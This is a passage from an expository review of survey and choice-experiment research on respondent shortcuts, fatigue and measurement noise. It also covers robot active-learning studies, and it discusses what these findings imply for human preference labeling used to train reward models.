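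Eckman and colleagues found strong support for avoidance and less for acquiescence, and describe their results as the first clear evidence that grouping leads to more accurate answers. The researchers in the 2011 experiment, who could also check some answers, had found no evidence that grouping reduced errors, but they did find more missing answers to the follow-up questions in the grouped format. Respondents who have truthfully said yes several times then face all the follow-ups together, and some may refuse to answer them. A US Census Bureau paper, *A Qualitative Study on the Effects of Grouped versus Interleafed Filter Questions*, adds that the grouped format may be more mentally demanding. Grouping may therefore make answers to the filter questions more accurate but answers to the follow-ups less complete.

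Eckman and colleagues report that underreporting "does not always occur", and it is unclear whether people who have learned to underreport keep doing so in later surveys. Kraemer, Silber and colleagues (2023), in *Satisficing Response Behavior Across Time*, cite research in which experienced members of survey panels reported fewer people in their households, perhaps to avoid questions about each person. Eckman and Kreuter (2013), in *Motivated Underreporting*, set up a more direct test in the LISS panel, a long-running Dutch internet survey, by randomly assigning respondents to question formats more than once. According to Kraemer and colleagues, Bach and Eckman used this experiment in an article and found no change in avoidance over time.

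Interviewers may take shortcuts too, since a no to a filter question also shortens their work. In one German survey, telephone interviewers, who were paid by the hour and closely monitored, tended to collect more yeses to filter questions as they gained experience, while interviewers who visited people at home, and were paid per interview and monitored less, tended to collect fewer. The interviewers weren't randomly assigned to these conditions, so the difference could have other causes. But it would make sense if interviewers learn from experience which answers save time, and how they are paid affects whether they use that knowledge.

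### Labeling tasks that work like filter questions

Some labeling tasks resemble an interleafed questionnaire in that one answer brings more work than another, and people soon find out which. A rater who flags a reply as harmful may have to choose a category and write a reason, while a rater who calls it safe can go straight to the next reply. Someone who reports a bicycle in a photograph may have to draw a box around it. A person who tells a household robot that it failed may have to show it the right movement.

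If raters leave out three in ten of the flags they should raise, a true harm rate of 10% will be measured as 7%. The missing flags probably won't be random, because people in the 2011 experiment avoided difficult follow-ups more than easy ones. Raters might therefore be most likely to skip a flag when the harm is subtle and hard to put into words. A reward model trained on those labels would learn to treat subtle harms as acceptable.

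None of these experiments tested a labeling interface, and there are reasons to expect raters to behave differently. Respondents report facts about their own lives that an interviewer usually can't check, while raters may know that someone will compare their labels with other people's, which makes it riskier to skip a flag. But raters also see the same form hundreds of times. If grouping keeps respondents honest, it does so because they don't yet know about the follow-ups, and a rater would know about them after the first batch.

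A developer could measure the effect by requiring a written reason from a random half of the raters and giving all the raters some replies that experts have already judged. The developer would need the expert judgments, as Eckman and colleagues needed records, because having to give a reason might discourage careless flags as well as correct ones, and the developer couldn't tell which from a count of flags alone.

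### Several prompts a day

In an experience-sampling study, phone prompts interrupt people several times a day with questions about what they are doing and how they feel. Of all kinds of survey, this one most resembles repeated requests for feedback from a robot or an app. Researchers have found conflicting results on whether it is worse to ask often or to ask many questions each time.

Eisele, Vachon and colleagues, in *The effects of sampling frequency and questionnaire length on perceived burden*, randomly assigned 163 students to three, six or nine prompts a day for 14 days. Each prompt opened a questionnaire of up to 30 or up to 60 items, which students had 90 seconds to start. They rated how much effort the questionnaire took and how much it disturbed them. On four of the days, they also met an item that told them to select "not at all". Longer questionnaires, but not more frequent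 prompts, increased burden and reduced the amount and quality of the data.

Payment may be part of the reason, because the researchers partly compensated students for extra prompts but not for extra questions. Students received €40, €60 or €80 depending on how many prompts they got per day, or about 95 cents per prompt for three a day and 63 cents for nine. Those with 60 items earned no more than those with 30.

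Ulitzsch, Viechtbauer and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the effect of experience sampling study design*, reanalyzed the same students' data and reached the opposite conclusion about carelessness. They used a statistical model that separates attentive from careless answers by the time spent on each screen, rather than relying on students' own reports of their attention. More prompts a day led to more careless answering, while the length of the questionnaire made no difference. Carelessness also rose faster from day to day among students who received more prompts, but no faster within a day. This looks more like declining motivation or habituation than tiredness from the day's prompts, which should have made carelessness rise faster within the day.

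Ulitzsch and colleagues also found no substantial relationship between their measure and the others, including students' own reports of attentiveness and the "not at all" item. A student might notice that instruction and still rush through the rest. Or the model might classify well-practiced students as careless, since the questions always came in the same order and students answering nine prompts a day would soon know them by heart. The researchers got the same result with several versions of the model, but that doesn't show what fast answers mean. A company that monitors raters with trick questions could reach a different conclusion about the same raters than one that monitors their speed.

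Other trials show more clearly that people can feel burdened and go on answering. In *The effects of assessment intensity on participant burden*, people who received frequent prompts reported much more burden than people who received fewer, a difference of 0.83 standard deviations, but their response rates (68% and 71%) did not differ significantly. Eisele and colleagues describe an earlier trial in which Stone and colleagues prompted 91 patients with chronic pain up to 12 times a day for two weeks. More prompts made the patients feel more burdened but didn't reduce how many they answered. People who have agreed to take part in a study may feel obliged to keep responding, as a paid rater would, so a high response rate is poor evidence that raters don't mind the work.

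Longer questionnaires can also change answers in a way that looks like an improvement. *The effects of design choices in ambulatory assessment studies on participant burden* reports that a longer questionnaire did not make people feel more burdened or answer fewer prompts, which contradicts Eisele and colleagues. But each person's answers varied less from one occasion to the next, and the relationships between different answers became weaker. The longer questionnaire presumably didn't make people's moods steadier, so they were probably paying less attention to how they felt at the moment. The equivalent in preference labeling would be a rater who answers repeated items more consistently because they have stopped reading closely.

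Burdened people's answers can drift toward the middle of a scale or away from it. *Intensive, Repeated Self-Report Measures* describes a small study in which researchers interviewed people after many months of prompts. They found that people coped with the burden by answering quickly, and that their answers became more neutral over time. In the long telephone interviews, people moved away from the middle instead. To correct tired raters' scores, a developer would first need to find out how those raters' answers change on the scale they are using.

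Very short questions might make frequent prompts easier to tolerate, but the evidence is thin. Eisele and colleagues cite a pilot study by Intille and colleagues in which 33 people answered either single questions on a smartwatch or sets of six on a phone. The watch group answered a larger share of the prompts and reported fewer distractions, but found the questions more disruptive. The devices, answer options and number of questions all differed, so the comparison can't show which of them mattered.

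### The same questions month after month

Raters often stay on a project for months, which could make them more skilled or less careful. Survey researchers face the same uncertainty with panels, whose members answer one survey after another. They call the effect of earlier surveys on later answers *panel conditioning*. To measure it, Kraemer and colleagues surveyed members of a German online panel six times. Their main analysis covers the 552 people who answered every month and completed all six rounds.

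To detect satisficing without guessing from suspicious-looking answers, they randomly gave each respondent one of two versions of a question in each round and compared the results. For instance, they asked whether the state or the individual should be responsible for adequate housing, and reversed the order of the two options for some respondents. In the first round, 78% chose the state when that option came first and 50% when it came last. Because the order was assigned at random, the 28-point gap must come largely from the order itself. In terms of the shortcut formula, it is as if 28% of people took whichever option came first and the rest considered the question properly, with 69% of those favoring the state.

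Other pairs of versions measured how readily people agreed with a statement and how often they said "don't know" when given the chance. The table gives the gap, in percentage points, that Kraemer and colleagues measured between the two versions of each question in the first and last rounds.

| Topic | Shortcut | Round 1 | Round 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adequate housing | Choosing the first option | 28 | 14 |
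| Trust in other people | Choosing the first option | 8 | 4 |
| Women in politics | Agreeing | 15 | 17 |
| Causes of crime | Agreeing | 13 | 14 |
| Courts | Saying "don't know" | 9 | 13 |
| Smart leaders | Saying "don't know" | 17 | 11 |

Some gaps shrank and others grew, with no consistent trend over the six rounds. The researchers also compared people who had answered these questions every time with a randomly chosen group who saw them only in the last round, after five surveys on other topics. The two groups satisficed to about the same extent. Waiting three months between surveys instead of one made no significant difference, and neither did people's education or how much they enjoyed thinking.

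The comparison between the two groups was too imprecise to rule out a moderate difference in either direction. Given its standard error, satisficing among people who had seen the questions before could plausibly have been about 60% weaker or 50% stronger than among the others, on the scale the researchers used. Respondents also belonged to a commercial panel and had probably completed many surveys already, so any habits people form in their first few surveys may have predated the experiment. Between 36% and 47% of people in the various groups dropped out before the last round, but they had satisficed about as much as those who stayed.

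Findings are mixed on whether people become more likely to give a whole block of items the same rating as they gain survey experience. Kraemer and colleagues cite Schonlau and Toepoel, who found that this became more common among experienced members of the LISS panel, and Sun and colleagues, who found no such increase. Kraemer and colleagues also note that most earlier research was not experimental. Their own surveys took about 35 minutes in the first round and 15 in each later one, with weeks in between, so they were much less demanding than daily rating work.

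The size of the gaps may matter more to a developer than the lack of a trend. Even in the 15-minute surveys, switching the order of two options shifted answers on housing by 14 to 21 points. If raters behave similarly, breaks and shorter shifts would not fix much of the problem, because raters would take some of the same shortcuts in short sessions.

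## Choice experiments: what happens over many comparisons in a row

Unlike panel members, who answer a few similar questions every month, people in a choice experiment make the same kind of decision many times in one sitting. This makes choice experiments the closest match to preference labeling outside machine learning. Participants see two or more options, each with a list of attributes, pick one, and move to the next set. Transport researchers use the method to find out what people would pay for a faster journey, and political scientists use it to learn what voters look for in a candidate. Political scientists call it a *conjoint* experiment, and economists call it a *stated choice* or *discrete choice* experiment.

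The analyst then fits a logit model, which comes from the same family as the Bradley–Terry model. Each attribute has a weight, the weighted attributes add up to a score, and the difference between two scores gives the probability of each choice. Suppose each minute of travel lowers a trip's score by 0.05 points and each dollar lowers it by 0.3. A trip that is ten minutes faster but a dollar more expensive scores 0.2 points higher, so the model predicts that 55% of people will choose it. Dividing the time weight by the price weight shows that these people would pay about $10 to save an hour.

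Analysts of choice experiments know exactly how the two options differed, so they can check whether people's choices became noisier during a session or whether people changed how much weight they gave each difference. A reward model, by contrast, has to learn its scores from the text of the replies.

### Thirty comparisons in a row

In 2015, a team of political scientists asked people to make 30 choices in a row, far more than most such studies do, to see when the answers would get worse. They recruited 4,921 people through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, and paid them $1.25 each. They repeated the experiment with 1,613 people from a second online panel. Each comparison showed two imaginary candidates for US president in a table of 4 to 20 attributes. Every table included education and party, and the other attributes came at random from a list that included abortion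 policy, income and favorite sport.

The researchers measured how much a change in one attribute raises a candidate's chance of winning the comparison, averaged over everything else in the tables. If people gave up reading and clicked at random, this effect would fall to zero. In the first comparison, it was 18.6 percentage points for education and 26.3 for party. The effects dropped to 15.2 and 23.8 in the second comparison and then changed little, ending at 14.0 and 23.3 in the thirtieth. Since each figure has a standard error of about one point, the changes after the second comparison could be due to chance. Hardly anyone dropped out, and the second panel showed the same pattern.

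A drop after a single comparison comes too early to be fatigue. People may have studied the first table closely and then used a quicker routine for the other 29.

The steady effects show that people kept using party and education, but they may have stopped reading the rest of the table. Someone who looked only at the party row and voted accordingly would still produce a strong party effect through the last comparison. The researchers partly checked for this by looking at other attributes, including age, military service and policy positions, and found that their effects also held steady.

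### More to read in each comparison

In a companion experiment, *Beyond the breaking point?*, Bansak, Hainmueller and colleagues (2019) varied the number of rows in the table instead. The effect of extra rows is hard to test because they also add information. A voter who can see a candidate's position on same-sex marriage no longer has to guess it from the party, so party would matter less even to a perfectly attentive voter. The researchers therefore looked for filler attributes that people couldn't guess from the main ones, such as the name of a candidate's famous relative.

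Participants then made 15 choices between candidates for the US Senate, with up to 35 filler rows around four main attributes. On Mechanical Turk, belonging to the participant's own party was worth 19.8 points with no filler and at least 14.7 with it. The other panel showed somewhat larger declines. For example, sharing the participant's view of same-sex marriage was worth 19.0 points with no filler and 12.2 with 35 filler rows.

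These fillers were irrelevant, so people could learn to skip them. A second study used hotel rooms, with fillers that guests might care about, such as the pillow material. This time the effects fell by more than half. An ocean view added 17.5 points with no filler rows, 14.1 with six and 8.2 with 18. A charge for internet access subtracted 30.3 points with none and 13.1 with 18.

Some of that decline may not come from carelessness. If people also care about pillows, the view will decide fewer choices, however closely they read. But participants also rated each room separately, and the effects on those ratings declined in much the same way, which makes this less likely to explain the whole drop. Bansak and colleagues emphasize that all the effects shrank by about the same proportion. More random choices would produce this pattern, whereas a shortcut such as looking only at the price of internet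 access would have preserved that effect while shrinking the others.

Chatbot replies are more like the hotel rooms than the candidates, because most of a long reply could matter. Together, the two experiments suggest that the amount of relevant material in each comparison may affect raters more than the number of comparisons, at least over a short session.

### The dispute over fatigue

Bradley and Daly published the best-known evidence for fatigue in 1994. Their participants made up to 16 choices between two options, with an average of 13, and scale fell significantly as they went on. Hess and colleagues mention a 2010 review of forecasts for California's high-speed railway that even suggested that model results are unreliable unless the models allow for this growing error.

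Hess and colleagues thought one data set was too little evidence for such a conclusion. They re-examined five travel surveys from four countries, which gave them nine samples, and ran six tests on each. In the first three tests, they allowed scale to differ from one choice to the next and checked whether the model fitted better, whether scale followed a trend, and whether people's apparent willingness to pay changed. In the other three, they used a separate model for each choice, so that the weights could change as well.

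The tests of fit and trend in scale use two kinds of model. The simpler one gives everyone the same weights, and the other lets the weights differ from person to person. The table shows scale at the last choice relative to the first, which is set to 1.

| Survey | People | Choices each | Scale at last choice, same tastes | Scale at last choice, differing tastes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta toll lanes, sample 1 | 1,563 | 8 | 1.00 | 1.15 |
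| Atlanta toll lanes, sample 2 | 1,146 | 8 | 1.17 | 0.97 |
| Atlanta toll lanes, sample 3 | 1,110 | 8 | 1.23 | 1.17 |
| Rail time, cost and safety | 397 | 15 | 1.61 | 0.87 |
| Danish commuters | 472 | up to 8 | 1.21 | 2.91 |
| Danish non-commuters | 1,725 | up to 8 | 0.61 | 1.97 |
| Sydney commuters | 237 | 16 | 1.34 | 1.78 |
| Sydney non-commuters | 205 | 16 | 1.09 | 1.68 |
| Second Australian city, commuters | 304 | 16 | 1.31 | 1.71 |

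Most of these figures are imprecise. In the simpler model, only two of the rises are statistically significant, along with the fall among Danish non-commuters. Still, if fatigue were common, most of the 18 figures should be below 1, but only three are.

The fall in scale among Danish non-commuters had little to do with tiredness. In their first choice, these people picked the left-hand option so often that travel time had no significant effect. This habit made their choices easy to predict, so the model assigned them a high scale. When the habit faded, scale seemed to drop. Hess and colleagues suggest that people may simplify their first choice because it is the hardest. Position bias was strongest here when people were fresh, so it is not a reliable sign of fatigue.

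Allowing scale to change made almost no difference to willingness to pay. Danish commuters, for instance, would pay 55.5 kroner to save an hour in the basic model and 53.4 in the one with changing scale. This is reassuring for transport planners, but it is a weak test of whether noise does harm, because willingness to pay is one weight divided by another, and anything that shrinks both equally cancels out. With the choices in random order, a change in scale could hardly have affected this ratio.

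In most samples, the weights themselves changed from choice to choice by more than scale could explain. Most of this variation looked random, though there were some trends. In the rail survey, people became more sensitive to time, cost and safety as they went on, which could mean they were discovering what they wanted. But choices involving safety were noisier than choices between time and money, and their relative noise increased later in the survey. Hess and colleagues acknowledge that people might have been putting less effort into the harder trade-offs, although they point out that overall scale did not fall. For a developer who sends raters increasingly difficult pairs, the relative increase in noise on harder choices may matter more than the overall scale.

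Hess and colleagues suspect that Bradley and Daly's findings were so different because of the study's design. Each participant had a personal set of nine options and saw random pairs from it until the researchers could work out a complete ranking. The same options may have kept coming back, which could have been tedious. The stopping rule may also have mattered, because only people whose ranking was still incomplete reached the last questions, and they may have differed from the rest. Ranking up to nine replies to one prompt, as OpenAI's contractors did for InstructGPT, also requires people to keep reconsidering the same few options. The 1994 result may apply more to that kind of work than to a series of fresh pairs.

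### Learning first, fatigue later

In several studies that Hess and colleagues review, scale rose for a while and then fell. Caussade and colleagues saw learning over the first nine choices and fatigue after that. Hu put the turning point at six choices, and Raffaelli and colleagues put it at ten out of 16. Brazell and Louviere found the same pattern in an experiment with 96 choices.

Other results don't fit this pattern. Phillips and colleagues found noisier answers in the second half of a 12-choice survey, while Bateman and colleagues found the least reliable answers in the middle of a sequence of 16 and the most reliable at the end. Adamowicz and colleagues found neither learning nor fatigue over eight choices. Savage and Waldman found that answers got worse among people who took their survey online, but not among those who received it by mail. This may be because people can put down a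 paper questionnaire and come back to it later.

Bech and colleagues gave separate groups 5, 9, 13 or 17 choices. People with nine choices answered more consistently than people with five, and people with 17 answered slightly less consistently than people with five. This supports the idea that people first learn and then tire, but the fatigue was mild. If a study didn't randomize the order of its choices, the point where answers become less consistent may just be where the harder questions came.

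A developer could reasonably conclude that the first few labels from a new rater need checking as much as the last few. The turning points are too inconsistent to use for deciding how long a shift should be.

### When only some people change

An average can stay flat while some people improve and others get worse. Campbell, Boeri and colleagues (2015), in *Learning, fatigue and preference formation in discrete choice experiments*, looked for such differences among 624 people in Ireland and Northern Ireland. Each participant made 16 choices about rare fish in Lough Melvin, a lake on the border. They could pick one of two conservation schemes, which saved different species at different tax costs, or do nothing and let all five species die out.

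When the researchers assumed that everyone followed the same pattern, scale was about 12% lower in the last four choices than in the four before, which looks like mild fatigue across the whole sample. They then used a model that sorted people into groups, some with stable answers and others whose weights or noise changed early, late or both, and it fitted the data much better. About two-thirds of people had stable weights and noise throughout, about 17% changed their weights, and about 17% became more or less noisy.

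The researchers use "fatigue" for any difference between the middle and the last choices, whatever its direction. Among people whose choices changed in randomness, the last choices were if anything less random than the middle ones, though the estimate is very imprecise. Tired people should choose more randomly. The late changes in how people weighted the attributes look more like a response to burden. In the last four choices, about 12% of participants became much more sensitive to price, and the value they placed on saving a fish fell to around zero. They may have stopped considering the species and started choosing by cost, but Campbell and colleagues say they can't confirm whether people changed their decision rules.

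The exact proportions depend on where the early, middle and late stages begin, and the researchers chose these boundaries by testing which fitted best. The share of stable people was generally between 60% and 70% whichever boundaries they used. If raters differ this much, a company would do better to track individuals than to shorten everyone's shift, since most people might gain nothing from a shorter one.

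How the analyst treats differences between people can also create or hide an effect of order. Czajkowski, Giergiczny and Greene (2014), in *Learning and Fatigue Effects Revisited*, argue that this explains a significant part of the disagreement between studies. For the rail survey in the table above, scale at the last choice is 1.61 if the analyst assumes everyone has the same tastes and 0.87 if the analyst allows tastes to differ, so the same answers could be interpreted as learning or as fatigue.

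Noise and shortcuts are easy to confuse as well. Sandorf (2018), in *Did You Miss Something?*, studied members of an internet panel who had moved on from the instructional videos too soon to have watched them in full. Their choices at first appeared noisier than other people's, but they were also more likely to ignore everything except cost. Once the model allowed for this, the difference in noise disappeared. The apparent extra noise had come from a simple rule that the first model left out. Similarly, an analyst who leaves length out of a model of raters' choices might mistake a preference for short replies for noise, and then expect more labels to average it out.

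Changing weights aren't necessarily a sign of lower quality either. *Polarization of Tastes* reports an experiment in which people made 144 choices about jobs, the longest sequence described here. People's preferences grew further apart during the experiment, while each person's choices remained consistent. According to the paper, this is evidence that people were forming preferences, and a growing spread shouldn't be treated as inconsistency. The paper leaves open whether the first or the last choices deserve more trust, since people may be hasty at the start and tired by the end.

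### Asking the same comparison twice

These studies all infer noise from how well a model fits. Clayton, Horiuchi and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting Measurement Error Bias in Conjoint Survey Experiments*, measured it directly by giving people the same comparison twice. They repeated eight published experiments on subjects such as immigration, housing and climate agreements with new participants. After five comparisons, participants saw the first one again with the positions of its two options swapped.

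When people faced the same choice again moments later, they picked the same option 77% of the time on average, with a range of 73% to 81% across the eight experiments. Random choice would give 50%. Inattention doesn't seem to be the main reason for the inconsistency, since the researchers had already removed anyone who failed an attention check. Across all the team's surveys, none of the 9,472 participants reported noticing the repeat.

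Clayton and colleagues attribute the inconsistency to what they call swapping error. Each person really prefers one option, but with probability τ picks the other by mistake. Two answers match if both are right or both are wrong, so

repeat consistency = (1 − τ)² + τ² = 1 − 2τ(1 − τ)

If people give the same answer 75% of the time, τ is about 15%. These errors don't simply cancel out, because every swapped answer counts against the option the person prefers. They shrink the effect of each attribute:

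measured effect = true effect × (1 − 2τ)

With τ at 15%, a true effect of 20 percentage points would appear as 14. The researchers correct for this by dividing the measured effect by (1 − 2τ), and they can estimate τ by repeating one question in the survey.

The formula also suggests that the 30 candidate comparisons may have worn people down only slightly. If people in that experiment began with a swapping error of 15%, a rise to about 18% would account for the fall in the education effect from 15.2 points at the second comparison to 14.0 at the thirtieth. A rise of less than one percentage point would account for the smaller fall in the party effect. On this reckoning, the difficulty of the comparisons caused far more mistakes than their number did.

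Noise causes more trouble when a researcher compares groups. Consistency on repeated comparisons varied systematically with personal characteristics and was often lower among younger people and men. If one group answers less consistently, its preferences look weaker even when they are just as strong. When Clayton and colleagues corrected for noise in each group separately, the difference between groups grew in about 82% of cases, shrank in 12% and changed direction in 5%. A developer comparing labels from the first and last hours of a shift has the same problem. Tired raters might seem to care less about accuracy when they are only making more mistakes, so the developer would need repeated pairs from both hours to tell the difference.

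The researchers found no systematic link between consistency and how much the two options differed, except in extreme and unrealistic examples. This is surprising because the logit model predicts more errors on close calls, which is why near-ties are a concern in active learning. But a close call for one voter may be an easy choice for another, so a pair's average consistency could hide the effect. One of their tests also had only about 50 people per pair in one sample and 100 in another, too few to detect moderate differences.

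### From tables to chatbot replies

Even 144 choices are few compared with a working week of preference labeling. Most choice experiments last only minutes, and participants don't come back the next day. They therefore provide plenty of evidence about the first half-hour of a rater's shift but very little about the fifth hour or the third month. In laboratory studies of mental effort, half an hour of demanding work had a measurable effect and a few minutes did not, so many choice experiments may stop too early to detect one.

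Conjoint comparisons are also easier than the comparisons raters make. A conjoint table puts each fact in its own row, and in the 30-comparison experiment the rows stayed in the same order for each person, who could soon find the important ones at a glance. A rater has to find the important facts in two long texts, and perhaps check whether they are true. The texts change every time, so practice can't reduce the reading nearly as much. The researchers warned that fatigue might set in sooner with less familiar or more complex subjects.

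Participants in choice experiments mostly come from online panels they chose to join, and many have taken a lot of surveys. They may be unusually good at repetitive questions, or may already have the habits a beginner would develop during the study. Paid raters also chose repetitive online work, so participants may resemble them fairly closely in this respect. Participants are much less like ordinary chatbot users, who never signed up to compare anything.

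Participants in choice experiments also report their own tastes, so they can't be wrong in the way that a rater who misses a factual error is. A developer could still use the method by having researchers write replies that vary randomly in length, tone, number of sources and factual accuracy, mix them into a normal day's work, and estimate how much weight raters give each feature in each hour of the shift. A fall in the weight on accuracy alone would suggest that raters had changed their standard or taken a shortcut, while a fall in all the weights would suggest that their choices had become more random.

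## Laboratory studies of people interrupted by computers and robots

People in a choice experiment have nothing else to do while they choose, but a robot's question may interrupt someone who is tidying the kitchen. Researchers have studied how such questions affect people's feelings, their performance on their own task, and the accuracy of their answers. Most of the research is about the first two, although accuracy matters most to a developer who trains a system on the answers.

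Early experiments with office work showed that interruptions can strain people without harming their performance. In *The Cost of Interrupted Work* (2008), Gloria Mark, Daniela Gudith and Ulrich Klocke asked 48 people to answer emails and interrupted some of them. The interrupted people finished the emails faster, apparently to make up for the interruptions, and the quality was no worse, but they felt more stress, frustration and time pressure. Timing also matters. In *If Not Now, When?* (2004), Piotr Adamczyk and Brian Bailey found that interruptions annoyed and frustrated computer users less between the main steps of a task than in the middle of one.

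A learning system that interrupts someone also learns from their answer. The person might protect their own work by giving the question very little thought. A study that measured only that work would then show no harm from the interruption, even though the careless answer had made the training data worse.

### A robot that asks while it learns

In *Designing Interactions for Robot Active Learners*, Cakmak, Chao and Thomaz (2010) had 24 people teach a humanoid robot called Simon to recognize simple pictures made from two paper shapes. A "house", for example, was any pink triangle above any square. The teacher put two shapes on the table and either told Simon whether they made a house or tested Simon by asking whether they did.

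Simon kept track of every rule that fitted the labels so far. Each picture has six features (the color, shape and size of its two pieces), and any of them might matter, so 2⁶, or 64, rules are possible after one correct example of a house. The most useful question is about a picture that is a house under half of the remaining rules, because either answer eliminates half of them. Six such questions reduce the 64 rules to one.

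Simon asked the teacher to rearrange the picture, for instance by replacing the bottom piece with a large pink circle. It could ask for only one piece to change at a time, so some of its questions taught it nothing and were only steps toward a useful one. The researchers told the teachers they didn't have to do what Simon asked.

Each person taught Simon in four modes, which differed in when the robot asked questions. The figures in the table come from Cakmak's *Guided Teaching Interactions with Robots* (2012), a doctoral thesis that also reports the experiment. Accuracy is the F1 score, which combines how many real houses Simon recognized with how rarely it mistook something else for a house. Teachers rated enjoyment and control from 1 to 7. A control rating of 7 means Simon was completely in charge.

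| When Simon asked | Accuracy | Taught the exact rule | Enjoyment | Control | Questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 77.8% | 6 of 24 | 4.9 | 2.5 | – |
| After every label | 100% | 24 of 24 | 5.5 | 4.5 | 79% |
| When the teacher's examples stopped helping | 98.6% | 23 of 24 | 5.5 | 3.3 | 69% |
| When the teacher invited a question | 97.5% | 20 of 24 | 6.0 | 3.3 | 66% |

Simon learned much more when it could ask questions, and the three question-asking modes did about equally well. When it couldn't ask, teachers overestimated what it knew. They thought it would get 88% of new pictures right, and many stopped teaching too early as a result. When it could ask, they slightly underestimated it and kept teaching after it had learned the rule, which is partly why questions didn't save a significant amount of time.

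Some of the improvement over the passive robot could come from practice or from easier pictures, because everyone started with the mode in which the robot asked no questions, and each mode always used the same picture. The researchers did vary the order of the other three modes.

Teachers had mixed feelings about constant questions. They rated this the easiest of the four modes, and one said it was easy "because I didn't have to think". Others found the questions annoying, felt unnecessary, or lost track of what they were trying to teach. On average, teachers still enjoyed constant questions slightly more than teaching a robot that never asked, which one person called "very dull". A questionnaire about effort alone would have missed the complaints, because the questions that annoyed people also saved them the work of thinking up examples.

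Many teachers also wanted to be in charge. When the researchers made them choose between the two milder modes, two-thirds preferred to invite the questions themselves. The rest preferred to leave the timing to Simon because it took less effort and seemed more balanced.

Giving people this control did not make them answer more often. The researchers had expected teachers to ignore more questions when Simon asked constantly, but they ignored fewer, and much of the reason seems to be that more of those questions were useful. When Simon asked after every label, 7% of its questions could teach it nothing, compared with about 26% when it asked only after the teacher's examples had stopped helping. In both modes, teachers answered roughly 85% of the useful questions and less than a fifth of the useless ones. Some teachers tested Simon on the picture it had requested and found that it already knew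 the answer.

Survey respondents also cited pointlessness as one thing that made a questionnaire burdensome. Paid raters usually can't skip a comparison that seems pointless, so they might rush it and give the developer a careless label, whereas Simon got no label at all.

Teaching was the whole task in this experiment, so it can't show how questions affect other work. The researchers did not report how many labels were wrong. All 24 people taught the exact rule when Simon asked constantly, which suggests they made few serious mistakes, although the learning method could recover from some errors. The questions were also easy, and a whiteboard reminded teachers of the rule. Sessions averaged five to seven minutes, and even in the constant mode Simon asked between six and seven questions, too few to tire anyone.

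A robot's question can also do harm if the person doesn't recognize it as a question. *Transparent Active Learning for Robots*, by Chao, Cakmak and Thomaz, describes the pilot for this experiment, in which Simon asked by pointing and lighting up its ears instead of speaking. Five of the seven people it questioned didn't realize what the gestures meant, and some thought that red ears meant anger. According to Cakmak, these five taught Simon to an average accuracy of 71%, compared with 80% for two people it never questioned and 94% for the two who eventually understood. These groups are tiny, but the misread gestures may have given people wrong ideas about what Simon already knew.

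### Quick answers can leave things out

Cakmak and Thomaz (2012), in *Designing Robot Learners that Ask Good Questions*, compared different kinds of question. Eighteen people taught Simon three kitchen skills by moving its arm, and it then asked two questions about each:

- For pouring cereal, Simon performed a movement and asked whether it was right.
- For adding salt, it moved its hand to a new starting position and asked for a demonstration from there.
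- For pouring soda, it asked about a feature of the task, such as whether it could pour from different heights.

People took about 3 seconds to judge a movement, 7 seconds to answer a question about a feature and 24 seconds to give a demonstration. The average for features was 4 seconds when the few cases in which someone didn't understand the question were excluded. Ten of the 18 people ranked judging a movement as the easiest, although the differences in ease were not statistically significant. Thirteen thought the questions about features were the smartest. Each kind of question was paired with only one skill, such as pouring cereal or soda, so people's opinions of the skills may have affected these rankings.

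These answering times exclude the time people spent waiting for the question. Simon needed 14 seconds to perform a movement and less than 10 to ask about a feature, and the whole exchange took about 17 seconds in either case. If a developer counted only answering time, judging a movement would seem to take less than half as long as answering a question about a feature.

Speed also made some answers less complete. Nearly everyone gave a plain yes or no when Simon asked about a movement or a feature, but some then explained in the questionnaire that the right answer depended on something else. One person had said yes to a way of pouring that would work only with a full box of cereal. Some people gave short answers because they didn't trust Simon to understand longer ones. The researchers did not score the answers, but they concluded that a robot should be able to understand replies such as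 "sometimes".

Preference labels can lose information in the same way. A rater might think that reply A is better for an expert and reply B for a beginner, but the interface may let them pick only one. In that case, making the task less tiring wouldn't help, because the rater has already worked out the complete answer but can't submit it.

### Questions from a robot teammate

In *Exploring the Cost of Interruptions in Human-Robot Teaming*, Mannem, Macke and colleagues (2023) measured how a robot's questions affect a person's other work. They had 30 students walk to one of four stations while remembering ten words, such as the names of fruits, and then write the words down. Each station required a pen of a different color, which a robot had to fetch. The robot asked the student where they were going to find out which pen to bring.

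Each student did one trial without a question and then 15 with one. The robot asked its question from 1.2 to 5 meters away, either at the start of the walk or partway through. Sometimes it asked a yes-or-no question that named a station or a shape on the station's sign, and sometimes it asked which station the student was going to.

The questions had almost no effect on the memory task. Students remembered about 7.5 of the ten words whether or not the robot asked anything. Of 27 comparisons with the question-free trial, only one was statistically significant, which is about what chance would produce. When the robot asked from five meters away, a slightly larger share of the words students wrote down were wrong.

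The students' opinions of the robot changed more, and they rated it as less helpful after every type of question. Ratings of distraction rose significantly only when the robot asked from five meters away or asked the open question, while the timing made no significant difference. Most of the changes were smaller than one point on a five-point scale. Mannem and colleagues think the changes may have been small because the exchange took only about five seconds.

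The question-free trial is a weak baseline because it always came first. Students may have improved at memorizing with practice, which could have hidden a small negative effect of the questions. The questionnaire also asked whether the teammate's question was distracting, which makes little sense after a trial without one.

Mannem and colleagues suggest that a robot should ask while it is nearby, even if it might not need the answer, to avoid asking from farther away later. This goes beyond the evidence, because the robot spoke at the same volume at every distance and may just have been harder to hear from five meters. Asking unnecessary questions also has a drawback, as some teachers ignored Simon's useless questions.

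The researchers planned to examine how the questions affected the accuracy of the students' answers but report no results on this. A person secretly controlled the robot and had it bring the right pen whatever the student said. Over 15 trials, students could have learned that a wrong answer had no consequences. People might take more care with a household robot that would bring them the wrong thing if they answered incorrectly.

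### Asking during the task or afterward

A robot can avoid interrupting someone by saving its questions until they have finished, but the person may then have to remember what they were doing and why. Hu and colleagues studied this trade-off in a laboratory furnished like a home. Their 18 participants, aged 19 to 33, wore smart glasses that shared their view with a robot. Each person put away three boxes of five everyday objects, with a different way of teaching the robot for each box:

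1. In the user-led round, participants decided what to tell the robot and when. The robot asked nothing.
2. In the post-task round, they put everything away first, then moved away from the table and answered the robot's questions.
3. In the in-task round, the EgoAsk system asked questions while they were handling the objects.

The researchers varied the order of the rounds and which objects went with each. In both rounds with questions, the robot sought the same information and could ask up to three questions per object. After each round, participants rated several burdens from 1 to 7, with 7 the greatest burden.

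| Burden | User-led | Questions afterward | Questions during |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall workload | 3.13 | 3.01 | 3.09 |
| Working out what the robot still needed to know | 4.67 | 2.87 | 2.72 |
| Having to recall the situation | 3.94 | 5.33 | 3.56 |
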